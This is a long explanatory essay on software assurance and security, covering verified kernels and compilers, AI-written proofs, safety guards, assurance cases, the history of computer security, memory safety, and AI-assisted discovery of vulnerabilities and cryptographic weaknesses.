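The proof took a lot of work, however. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports that it covered 7,500 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of proof script, or about 27 for each line of code. Design, documentation, programming and verification took about 25 person-years, including a good deal of research and new tools. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the program.

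About 80 per cent of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved concerned preserving invariants. One invariant might be that every link in a list points to the right place, and the team then had to show that no other part of the kernel could damage the list. They kept the problem manageable by proving the kernel correct only for a single processor. Proofs are much harder when several activities run at once, which is also when race conditions like the Therac-25's arise.

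### Faults outside the proof

The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the assembly code, the start-up code and the compiler were correct. There was good reason to doubt this of compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their answers. If one version's answer differed from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. This is N-version programming again, but the vote is used to expose faults instead of masking them.

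"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, compiled a correct comparison incorrectly, so that the resulting program evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert did much better. Csmith found faults in it too, but in parts its developers had not proved correct. In the middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster, Csmith found faults in all the other compilers but none in CompCert. By early 2011, Csmith had tested CompCert's latest development version for about six years of processor time without making it produce wrong code.

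The seL4 team has since closed this gap by extending the proof to binary code, the instructions that the processor runs, as Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* reports. Proving the binary correct removes the need to trust the compiler. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes the same kind of proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which most PCs use.

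Other gaps remain where proved code depends on parts that were not proved. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 faults found in a study of three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the code that connected the proved part to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications and two were in verification tools. In one case, the proof assumed that no message would arrive twice, but the system used a network protocol that can deliver duplicates. The researchers found no faults in the proved protocols.

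*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a similar result from a test in 2026. AI agents had written a compression program and proved it correct using Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Over 105 million runs, the test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the software that all Lean programs run on. It also crashed the part of the program that reads archive files, for which nobody had written a proof.

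These studies mostly support formal verification, because testers looked hard for faults in proved code and found very few. They also show that the boundary between proved and unproved code is worth testing. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test that boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 faults they had found.

Tests at the boundary won't help if engineers proved the wrong property. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) lists three ways a machine-checked proof can mislead: its starting assumptions may be false, the requirements may be incomplete, or a fault in the checking program may let a bad proof through. The last is the easiest to guard against. The seL4 team's tool can export its proofs for a small, separate program to recheck, but no checker can detect a missing requirement.

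### Proofs written by AI

For most software, 25 person-years was far too much work for a proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a way that takes much less work. In a project with a company called Theorem, the language model Claude took a few weeks to write proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use.

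The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. For each test, Claude had to prove a statement about all inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for any input under 64 MB, each of 239 compiled test programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never have covered them all.

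The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the parts of a library that the 239 programs use, and in some cases Claude first had to mend a bug, so users of the old version don't benefit.
- It applies to code compiled for RISC-V processors, running one task at a time with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. The same library compiled for a laptop consists of different instructions.
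- It doesn't cover whether the output is right. An image library could turn every picture upside down and still meet all the terms.

This property is much weaker than the one Klein and colleagues proved for seL4, but it is still valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the length of Claude's proofs at a billion lines. Nobody will read proofs that long, but *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that this isn't necessary, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. The checker is a program small enough for people to examine thoroughly.

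People still have to read the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (National Academies, 2025) says that few programmers use formal specifications partly because many find them hard to write. Keles adds that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A buyer should ask which property the proof establishes, for which version of the program and under what assumptions.

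### Guards

A proof checker can be small because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Engineers use the same fact to protect systems that are too complicated to prove correct. They add a guard, which is a simple, well-checked component that monitors the complex one and blocks or overrides unsafe behaviour.

Suppose a program decides the order in which 20 trains cross a busy junction. There are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, and a program that looks for the one with the least delay may be long and hard to analyse. A guard needs only to compare 190 pairs of trains to check that no two would be on the same stretch of track at once. If it finds a conflict, it keeps a signal red. As long as the guard works, a mistake in the planning program can make the trains late but can't make them collide.

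*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends keeping the parts of a system that do its ordinary work separate from those that prevent harm, so that as little code as possible needs the strictest checks. In a nuclear plant, for example, a guard can enforce limits on pressure, temperature and flow without detailed information about what is happening in the core. The beam-cutting circuit that AECL announced for the Therac-25 is a hardware guard.

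Guards fail too, most obviously when they rely on the same information as the component they monitor. If the planner makes an unsafe move once in 1,000 and the guard misses one unsafe move in 1,000, only one move in a million should be unsafe and get past the guard. But suppose both use the same track sensors, and rust on the rails hides a train from them on one move in 10,000. Unsafe moves would then get through about 100 times as often as first calculated, even if the guard's code were perfect.

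A guard can also intervene when it shouldn't. The rule that shut down Ariane 5's two working navigation units was a kind of guard, meant to keep a broken unit from steering the rocket. False alarms are acceptable for the train guard because a train can wait at a red signal. A rocket in flight can't stop, so the guard on a system like that has to hand control to something that works, and engineers have to design and check that backup too.

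### Staged release and rollback

CrowdStrike's file checker was supposed to block bad updates, but let the faulty July file through. If a check like this misses a fault, a staged release can limit the damage. The company sends the update to a small group of machines, waits, and sends it to more only if nothing goes wrong.

If an update runs on 1,000 typical machines for a day without a crash, then by the rule of three the company can be 95 per cent confident that it crashes fewer than three machines in 1,000 per day. On ten million machines, that could still mean 30,000 crashes a day. A second stage of 100,000 machines, also without a crash, would lower that limit to 300, which is why companies usually release updates in stages of increasing size.

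Staged release works well for faults that show up quickly and visibly on ordinary machines. The CrowdStrike fault would have crashed the first group within minutes. But staged release would not have caught Microsoft's gateway fault, which took months to appear. It would also miss the midnight fault if the first pumps went to a day-surgery ward. Silent errors like Horizon's are even harder to catch, because the company sees no crashes.

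Rollback wasn't a quick fix for Microsoft, whose change was months old, or for CrowdStrike's customers, whose machines kept restarting. It can also fail if the new version has saved data in a form the old one can't read. And if the update contained a security fix, rolling back restores the vulnerability.

### Is a good process evidence of a good product?

An aircraft maker has to convince a regulator that its flight-control software is safe before the aircraft enters service, rather than trying the software on a small share of passengers first. It usually does this by following DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 that sorts software by how bad the consequences of a failure could be. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, the developers have to meet 71 objectives, and someone independent has to check 30 of them.

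Many of the objectives concern traceability. The developers must be able to show which code and which tests belong to each requirement, and to account for any code that no requirement calls for. They must also measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At Level A, this includes showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the pump gives a dose only when the gap is long enough and the patient is breathing normally, three tests are enough:

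| Gap long enough? | Breathing normal? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Dose |
| No | Yes | Refusal |
| Yes | No | Refusal |

With ten conditions, testers may need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024. But the pump with the midnight fault would pass all three tests if somebody ran them in the afternoon.

DO-178C doesn't require developers to show how often the software fails, and critics have long asked whether following such a standard shows that a product is good. Johnson and Butler complained that DO-178A, an earlier version, led regulators to examine how a system was developed more than the system itself. Littlewood's point about the lack of data on development processes supports the critics. For defence software, the National Academies recommend "automatically verified evidence, when possible, not manually vetted documents".

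Bloomfield and Rushby defend the traditional approach with a statistical argument. Suppose experts have reviewed all the work on a program and are 95 per cent sure it contains no dangerous faults. It then runs for *n* hours without a failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who knew nothing about the program beforehand would give it a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10*n* hours without failing. For the experts, the chance is at least 96 per cent, even on the worst assumption about how often a faulty version would fail. On this reasoning, 10,000 hours of testing can support 100,000 hours of flying, which might be enough for a small fleet's first year. Experience from that year then supports the next, when more aircraft are flying.

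The argument is sound, but nearly all the confidence in its conclusion comes from the experts' judgement. A program with a 95 per cent chance of having no dangerous faults already has at least a 95 per cent chance of never failing dangerously, so the test adds little more than one percentage point. If the experts should have been only 50 per cent sure, the conclusion no longer holds.

Confidence in software is easier to defend if the process included a close look at the product. DO-178C requires this, because its reviews and tests examine the particular code that will fly, so the complaint about DO-178A is too harsh for the current version. A supplement to the standard also lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs. However, the standard starts from the requirements for the aircraft's systems, and someone else has to make sure that those requirements, where accident investigators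 have found most of the problems, are right.

### An assurance case for the pump

If so much depends on what experts believe, they should write down their reasons. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its authors start with a main claim, divide it into smaller claims, and support each of those with evidence. A small one for the corrected pump might look like this:

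| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | On this ward, the pump never gives a dose less than 30 minutes after its previous one |
| Argument | The pump gives a dose only if its motor runs, so it is enough to show that the program never orders an early dose and that the motor runs only when the program orders it |
| Evidence about the program | The three-step proof, and a search of the code for anything else that changes the stored time |
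| Evidence about the motor | An inspection of the circuit, and 5,000 test cycles without an unordered dose |
| Recorded doubt | The proof assumes that nobody resets the clock, but a nurse moves it forward an hour every spring |

The doubt is serious because the proof, though valid at every step, assumes that the clock runs steadily. Suppose a patient gets a dose at 00:50. Ten minutes later the nurse changes the clock from 01:00 to 02:00, and at 02:05 the patient presses the button again. The true gap is 15 minutes, but the program computes 75, so the pump gives the next dose too early.

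The engineers could make the pump count minutes from when it was switched on, since no one needs to adjust that count. But the count restarts if the power fails, which raises another doubt. They could answer that doubt by making the pump wait 30 minutes after every restart, and would then have to redo the proof for the new program.

The table also makes it easier to see what the claims leave out. The main claim covers only doses given by the pump, not drugs that a nurse injects by hand.

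### Nimrod and the charge of confirmation bias

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The safety case that BAE Systems drew up for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case became a paperwork exercise because of a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, having flown for 30 years. But the review found that the leaked fuel most probably came from in-flight refuelling, which the RAF had added only in 1982,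 so the earlier years of flying did not involve that danger.

Leveson has criticised safety cases more generally, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. This is confirmation bias, and a neat diagram of claims can make the argument more convincing without making it more accurate. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and rename them "risk cases".

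Bloomfield and Rushby propose a stricter form of assurance case, which they call Assurance 2.0. The people who write the case have to look for doubts, record them in the case and resolve them, as the pump's engineers did with the clock. They should stop only when they can't think of any credible new information that would change the decision. Each step of the argument should rest on an established theory of why that kind of evidence supports that kind of claim, and other people should try to defeat the argument.

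Assurance 2.0 also requires authors to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. A pump would pass a daytime test with or without the midnight fault, so the test is no evidence about midnight. The same comparison would have helped with the Nimrod, since an aircraft with a dangerous duct could easily fly for many years before fuel reached the duct.

Recording and resolving doubts is a good way to counter the bias that comes from looking only for favourable evidence. It is less help against ignorance, because somebody has to know that nurses change the clocks before they can record it as a doubt. It may not help much against indifference either, because an organisation that wants quick approval can record a dozen trivial doubts and resolve them all. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found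 that QinetiQ had approved the work without properly checking it. A reviewer with the time to look for serious doubts, and the authority to delay the project over them, would probably have helped more than a better format for the safety case.

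## Why has security remained a contest between attackers and defenders?

Much of the evidence in an assurance case concerns how often something goes wrong by chance. That evidence is much weaker when an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Rare faults and chosen inputs

Suppose a program fails on one input in 10¹⁵. If a million ordinary inputs arrive each second, the fault causes a failure about once in 32 years. A billion random tests would have a one-in-a-million chance of exposing it. But someone who knows that input can cause the failure on the first attempt and repeat it whenever they like.

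Attackers rarely find such inputs by guessing alone. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, notes that the most important vulnerabilities usually lie behind long chains of conditions. If a chain has five conditions and one random input in 1,000 satisfies each, only one in 10¹⁵ satisfies all five. But if the program responds differently whenever an input gets one condition further, such as with a new error message or a slightly longer delay, an attacker can work on the conditions one at a time. That takes about 1,000 attempts per condition, or 5,000 in all. An attacker who can read the code may need far fewer.

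An attacker changes which faults are worth fixing. Programmers could reasonably leave the rarest faults in Adams's IBM figures unfixed, because those faults caused so few failures. But an attacker who can exploit one of them has no reason to prefer a common fault.

A clean test record is also weak evidence of security. Livshits argues that when an AI tool tests a program by attacking it, "not found" often just means "not reached". The tool has a fixed budget and must not damage anything, while a real attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes.

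### Ware, Anderson and Multics

The American military ran into this problem in the 1960s, when computers began to serve many users at once. Until then it had protected secret data mainly by isolating the whole machine. In *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), a Defense Science Board task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, where every user had a security clearance and worked at a guarded terminal, but not an open one with uncleared users on unprotected lines.

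Ware (1970) thought the most serious software risk was probably incomplete design. An operating system was too large to test under every condition, so its designers could leave unforeseen loopholes, and an attacker might search for them. Yet Ware's certification procedure came from reliability engineering. Evaluators were to estimate the probability that each security function would fail and combine these estimates into a figure for the whole system. This method works for a circuit that breaks at random, but the chance that a loophole causes harm depends mostly on whether an attacker knows about it.

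Few computer makers could have learned from the report at the time, because the Defense Department kept it confidential until 1975.

In a second study, the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) wrote that designers had assumed violations would be accidents and had dismissed deliberate attacks as unrealistic for commercial customers. Expert groups called tiger teams had tried to break into various systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson thought even a failed attempt would have shown little, because the result depended so much on who was in the team. Finding flaws this way and fixing them, which became known as "penetrate and patch", didn't make a system secure either, because nobody could tell how many flaws were left.

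Anderson wanted designers to put the essential checks into one small mechanism, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tried to use data or another program, the monitor would check whether the user had permission. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for it to serve as its own monitor.

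Multics, another Honeywell system, was a harder target because security had been one of its main goals from the start. When the Air Force proposed improvements, Honeywell declined because it thought Multics was secure enough. Paul Karger and Roger Schell therefore evaluated it for the Air Force, which published the results in 1974. They found significant vulnerabilities. They also planted a trap door, a hidden way past the security checks, in the development system at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) consider this much more important than the vulnerabilities they found. They had made the trap door harmless and hinted at it in their published report, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it produced an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

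Another of their trap doors responded only to a secret key, so that nobody would set it off by accident or in testing. If the key were 50 random bits, about one input in 10¹⁵ would set it off.

Karger and Schell concluded that Multics needed to be rebuilt around a small kernel that people could verify. Work on such a kernel began, but the Air Force ended its part in the work in 1976. Klein and colleagues published their proof of the seL4 kernel 33 years later.

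### Memory corruption

Multics had almost no buffer overflows, the flaw that later became the most common way to break into a computer. In a buffer overflow, a program copies incoming data into a space that is too small and overwrites the memory next to it. That memory often includes the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current routine ends. An attacker who controls the incoming data can change that address and take over the program.

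The Multics programmers mostly avoided buffer overflows because they used PL/I, a language in which every piece of text has a maximum length and the compiled program cuts off anything longer. In C, the language of most later operating systems, programmers have to check the length themselves. As attackers exploited the places where programmers had forgotten to check, defenders mostly kept the C code and added protections around it.

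| Protection | How it works | How attackers got round it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable data | The processor refuses to run anything stored as data | They reused pieces of the program's own code |
| Canary | A secret value sits next to the return address, and the program stops if the value has changed | They found out the secret value first, or overwrote something else |
| Random layout | The system puts code and data at different addresses each time | They used a second flaw to learn the addresses |
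| Shadow stack | The system keeps a protected copy of each return address and compares the two | They changed other data, such as a record of whether the user is an administrator |

In their 2013 survey of this contest, *Eternal War in Memory*, László Szekeres and three colleagues divided attacks into steps and showed which step each protection blocks. They found that protections rarely came into wide use if they slowed programs by more than about 10 per cent. Checking every use of memory in C would have stopped most of these attacks, but it slowed programs too much, so defenders used faster measures that left the flaws in place and blocked particular ways of exploiting them.

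Some of the delay came more from slow adoption of known defenses than from clever attackers. In the early 1970s, the Multics hardware could already prevent data from being run as code. PC processors had a similar feature, but Karger and Schell complained in 2002 that many operating systems had only recently begun to use it.

The protections did make attacks harder. An attacker who once needed a single flaw now often needs two or three, and must make them work together reliably.

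### Viruses, spam and CAPTCHAs

Defenders also try to recognise attacks as they arrive. For computer viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs, Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no detector can be perfect. The argument is short:

1. Suppose a detector can examine any program, always gives an answer, and is always right about whether the program is a virus.
2. Someone writes a program that runs this detector on itself and spreads only if the answer is "not a virus".
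3. If the answer is "virus", the program never spreads, so it isn't one. If the answer is "not a virus", it spreads, so it is one.

The detector is wrong in both cases, so no detector can be right about every program. Cohen's proof still allows a detector that makes only one kind of mistake. A computer that refuses to run any program containing an instruction to change another file would stop viruses, but it would also block most word processors.

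In practice, early scanners looked for stretches of code from known viruses, so virus writers produced viruses that changed their own code with every copy. Scanners then began to run suspicious programs in a simulated computer and record what they did. Some virus writers responded by making their programs do nothing if they appeared to be in a simulation.

Virus writers can usually buy a virus scanner and test a new virus against it before releasing it. Karger and Schell similarly tested their programs on a duplicate Multics before attacking the one at MIT. They warn that after such testing, an intrusion detection system may have only one anomaly to detect, and that a skilled intruder can erase the evidence before anyone reacts.

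Spammers and the developers of spam filters have similarly responded to each other's changes. Spammers began misspelling words that filters blocked. When filters learned from users which messages were junk, spammers padded their messages with innocent text or put them in pictures. Filters now also use the sender's past behaviour, which is harder to disguise.

Spam has never stopped, but email remains usable because a filter doesn't have to be perfect to make spam unprofitable. Suppose it costs $100 to send a million messages, and one recipient in 50,000 buys something that earns the sender $20. Without a filter, the sender takes in $400. A filter that stops 99 per cent of the messages cuts this to $4. Senders who use stolen computers pay much less than $100, which helps explain why spam persists.

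Defenders fared worse with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters, which most people could read and programs could not. As programs improved, designers distorted the letters further, and people began to struggle to read them. In 2014 Google reported that its software could read its hardest distorted text with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Attackers could also pay people to solve the puzzles. Websites switched to pictures, and then to judging visitors by how they behaved on the page.

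Spam filters can exploit spammers' permanent need to reach huge numbers of people cheaply. CAPTCHAs based on letter puzzles, by contrast, depended on computers being bad at reading, which researchers all over the world were trying to change for unrelated reasons.

### Does the attacker always have the advantage?

People who think the contest is permanent usually argue that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while the defender has to close them all. If a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities and the defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, they will miss ten on average. Their chance of finding all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Programmers also introduce new vulnerabilities as they add code.

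The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that one flaw is enough for an attack, which depends on the design. If an attacker has to get through three barriers, each with a 50 per cent chance of containing a usable flaw, the attack is possible in one system out of eight. Reducing the chance for each barrier to 10 per cent makes that one system in 1,000. These figures require the barriers to be independent, though, and a capable attacker will look for a single flaw that gets past several of them, just as rust on the rails could defeat both a train planner and its guard.

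An intruder who has to take several steps can be caught at any of them, so in that part of the contest the attacker must avoid every mistake. Defenders also choose what there is to attack. They decide which machines to connect and which records to keep, and nobody can steal a record that a company has deleted. By choosing a suitable programming language, they can also eliminate a whole class of flaws instead of looking for each one.

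### Google's test of memory-safe languages

The Rust language is designed to prevent memory errors while remaining fast enough for operating systems. *CHERI under Fault Injection (2026)* describes its two main checks. Before a program runs, the compiler rejects code that could use memory after giving it up. While the program runs, it checks each list position it uses against the list's length. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation (2026)* presents the growing use of Rust as part of a wider move away from adding safety to C afterwards.

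CrowdStrike's programmers left out the second check. In ordinary Rust code, the program would have stopped instead of reading past its 20 entries. Inside the kernel, stopping might still have crashed the computer, so Rust's protection against attackers doesn't necessarily prevent an outage.

Google has reduced memory vulnerabilities in Android, the operating system of most of the world's phones, mainly by writing new code in Rust, without replacing all the old C and C++. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft each attributed about 70 per cent of their security vulnerabilities to memory errors. In Android, the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall simply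 because other kinds of flaw became more common.

Vander Stoep also compares Android's Rust code directly with its C and C++ code. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines in C and C++. Google calls this a more than 1,000-fold reduction, although the two figures give a ratio of 5,000.

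A single vulnerability is very little data. But if the expected number were five or more, Google would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding one or none, and even at five, Rust's vulnerability density would be about 1,000 times lower than that of C and C++. A bigger problem is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it. If they have found only a tenth of its memory vulnerabilities so far, the density would still be 500 times lower, so only a much larger bias would change the conclusion.

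Critics of Rust often point to its "unsafe" blocks, in which programmers can do some things that the compiler can't check. These make up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If they had as many vulnerabilities per line as C, they would have contained about 200.

The one that Google did find was a buffer overflow in unsafe code for reading images, and Google fixed it before any public release. An older protection would have kept attackers from using it anyway. Android surrounds some blocks of memory with guard pages, which no program may touch, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently changing other data. Vander Stoep takes this as a reason to keep such protections alongside Rust.

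Attackers still have many flaws to exploit. *Vulnerability Abundance* lists several kinds that Rust doesn't prevent, including errors of logic and injection, in which a program treats a user's text as a command. The painkiller pump's midnight fault is an error of logic that would occur in any programming language. Android's update for November 2026 fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities, the most severe of which let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Such a total also depends on how hard people look for flaws, and AI tools have made looking much easier.

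So "eternal war" is too pessimistic about memory corruption. Defenders had a good solution in PL/I by the 1970s, gave it up for speed and convenience, and now have it again in a form that programmers will use. The description still fits software as a whole, because attackers can move to other kinds of flaw.

### Cryptography

Cryptography seems to be the exception, because an attacker can know everything about a good cipher except the key and still be unable to read a message. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take around 10¹⁹ years. Adding one more bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the user.

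A secret key is a rare input, much like the one that triggered the trap door in Multics. It protects the message as long as an attacker can't find it piece by piece. If a program shows signs of progress, an attacker can satisfy a chain of five conditions one at a time. A good cipher prevents this kind of search for the key because it doesn't reveal when a guess is nearly right.

Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have no such shortcut. People trust them because experts have tried to break them for decades and failed. Anderson found this kind of evidence unconvincing when it came from tiger teams, but it is much stronger for ciphers. A cipher is small, public and unchanged for years, so each failed attempt to break it adds to what is known about it. Failed attempts on an operating system don't add up in the same way, because the system changes between one team's attempt and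 the next.

The programs that carry out the mathematics of encryption have the same kinds of faults as other software. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a missing length check in OpenSSL, a library that many websites used for encryption. The flaw let attackers read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys, without breaking any cipher.

In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography as well. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

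On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had independently shown part of the internet's cryptography to be weaker than people had thought. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they had been there from the start. They were latent faults that decades of expert attacks had apparently not exposed, at least in public.

The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the US government and withheld their methods. They didn't name the weak algorithms, but they recommend moving to the US government's post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. This suggests that the weaknesses are in algorithms those standards are meant to replace. The new standards use different mathematics, which researchers chose because quantum computers may one day break the older algorithms.

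Three days earlier, the US government had called on organisations to speed up that move. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed, supported the call. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

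Defenders were in a far better position than they usually are, so the announcement does not prove that cryptography is just like other software. The replacement already existed, because researchers had spent years preparing for quantum computers. The people who found the weaknesses also told the government first, although the statement includes a warning that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too.

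It is harder to know how far to trust the replacement. The attack on HAWK shows that a new design intended to resist quantum computers can still be weak. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was just choosing new ones. Algorithms that survive AI attacks will deserve more confidence than earlier ones did at the same age. Green also allowed for a worse outcome, in which AI undermines all the hard problems that such algorithms depend on.

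Even a quick replacement of the algorithm can't protect messages that attackers have already copied. If any of the weaknesses affect encryption, and not only digital signatures, attackers may be able to read messages they recorded years ago.

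## Does finding flaws faster make software safer?

When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography, replacement algorithms were already available. For most software flaws, someone has to write a fix after the flaw is found, and users then have to install it. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Whether a discovery does more good than harm therefore depends partly on whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway.

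### Are vulnerabilities running out?

If a program has 50 vulnerabilities, fixing 40 of them leaves attackers with little to find. If it has 50,000, fixing 40 makes almost no difference. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, asked which of these real software is more like, and started from a researcher who has just found a flaw and can do one of two things:

- Announce it along with a fix. Attackers learn of the flaw and attack everyone who hasn't installed the fix yet. Call this harm *A*.
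- Keep quiet. If no attacker ever finds the flaw, no harm follows. With probability *p* an attacker does find it and uses it secretly for a while, doing harm *S*, until someone notices and the announcement follows anyway. The expected harm is *p*(*A* + *S*).

Announcing is better only if *p*(*A* + *S*) is greater than *A*. If the secret attacks would do half as much harm as the public ones, *p* has to be more than two thirds.

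To estimate *p*, Rescorla looked at whether the supply of flaws was shrinking. If people keep finding flaws in an old program at a steady rate, the supply must be very large, and an attacker is unlikely to hit on any particular one. Rescorla used a US government database to count discoveries in four operating systems, including 111 in Windows NT 4.0 and 106 in Solaris 2.5.1, and found no statistically clear decline in any of them. When flaws were grouped by the year they first appeared, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in discoveries. Pooling all 1,391 flaws also showed a clear decline, but this method exaggerates it because new programs can't yet contain old flaws. Even with that exaggeration, the fitted curve implies that finding half the flaws takes 2.8 years. Rescorla concluded that the evidence didn't show enough improvement to justify the effort.

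Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) reached the opposite conclusion. They thought the database was unreliable about when each flaw first appeared, so they worked this out from the source code. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security a high priority, and traced 140 vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2005 back to the version that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, too large a drop to put down to chance. Using a reliability growth model, they estimated that 67.6 per cent of the flaws in that first version had been found, which would leave about 42.

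The two results conflict less than they appear to. OpenBSD's decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year, and Rescorla had only about three years of data on two of the four systems. He had nearly seven years on the other two, though, so time can't be the whole explanation. Reports can also fall because fewer people are looking for flaws. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

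More data strengthened the case for depletion. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, up to 2020. They found that both had become more secure, although newer code was not necessarily better than old code.

Then in 2026 Mozilla searched for bugs with Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic had given to selected organisations but not to the public. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by the model. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, meaning that ordinary activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them. The bugs it describes from Mozilla's work with AI models include one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. In April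 alone, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, whereas Willison's monthly figures for all of 2025 total 258.

So Firefox was running out of the flaws that earlier methods could find, and a better method found many more. Ozment and Schechter's estimate of 42 remaining flaws likewise covers only those that people would eventually find by searching in the same way, because it comes from a model fitted to past discoveries.

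Mozilla still thinks that "the defects are finite", mainly because the AI found nothing that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Firefox's designers divided it into parts that people can understand, so Mozilla doesn't expect future models to uncover new kinds of flaw. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a few months' experience, and Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all the latent bugs.

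### What happened to Project Glasswing's findings

People also used this model to search many programs other than Firefox. Under Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, about 50 partner organisations used it on their own software and within about a month found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives this figure and early results from Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard tracks what happened to the findings from those projects. In the table, the May figures for reports and patches come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

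| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
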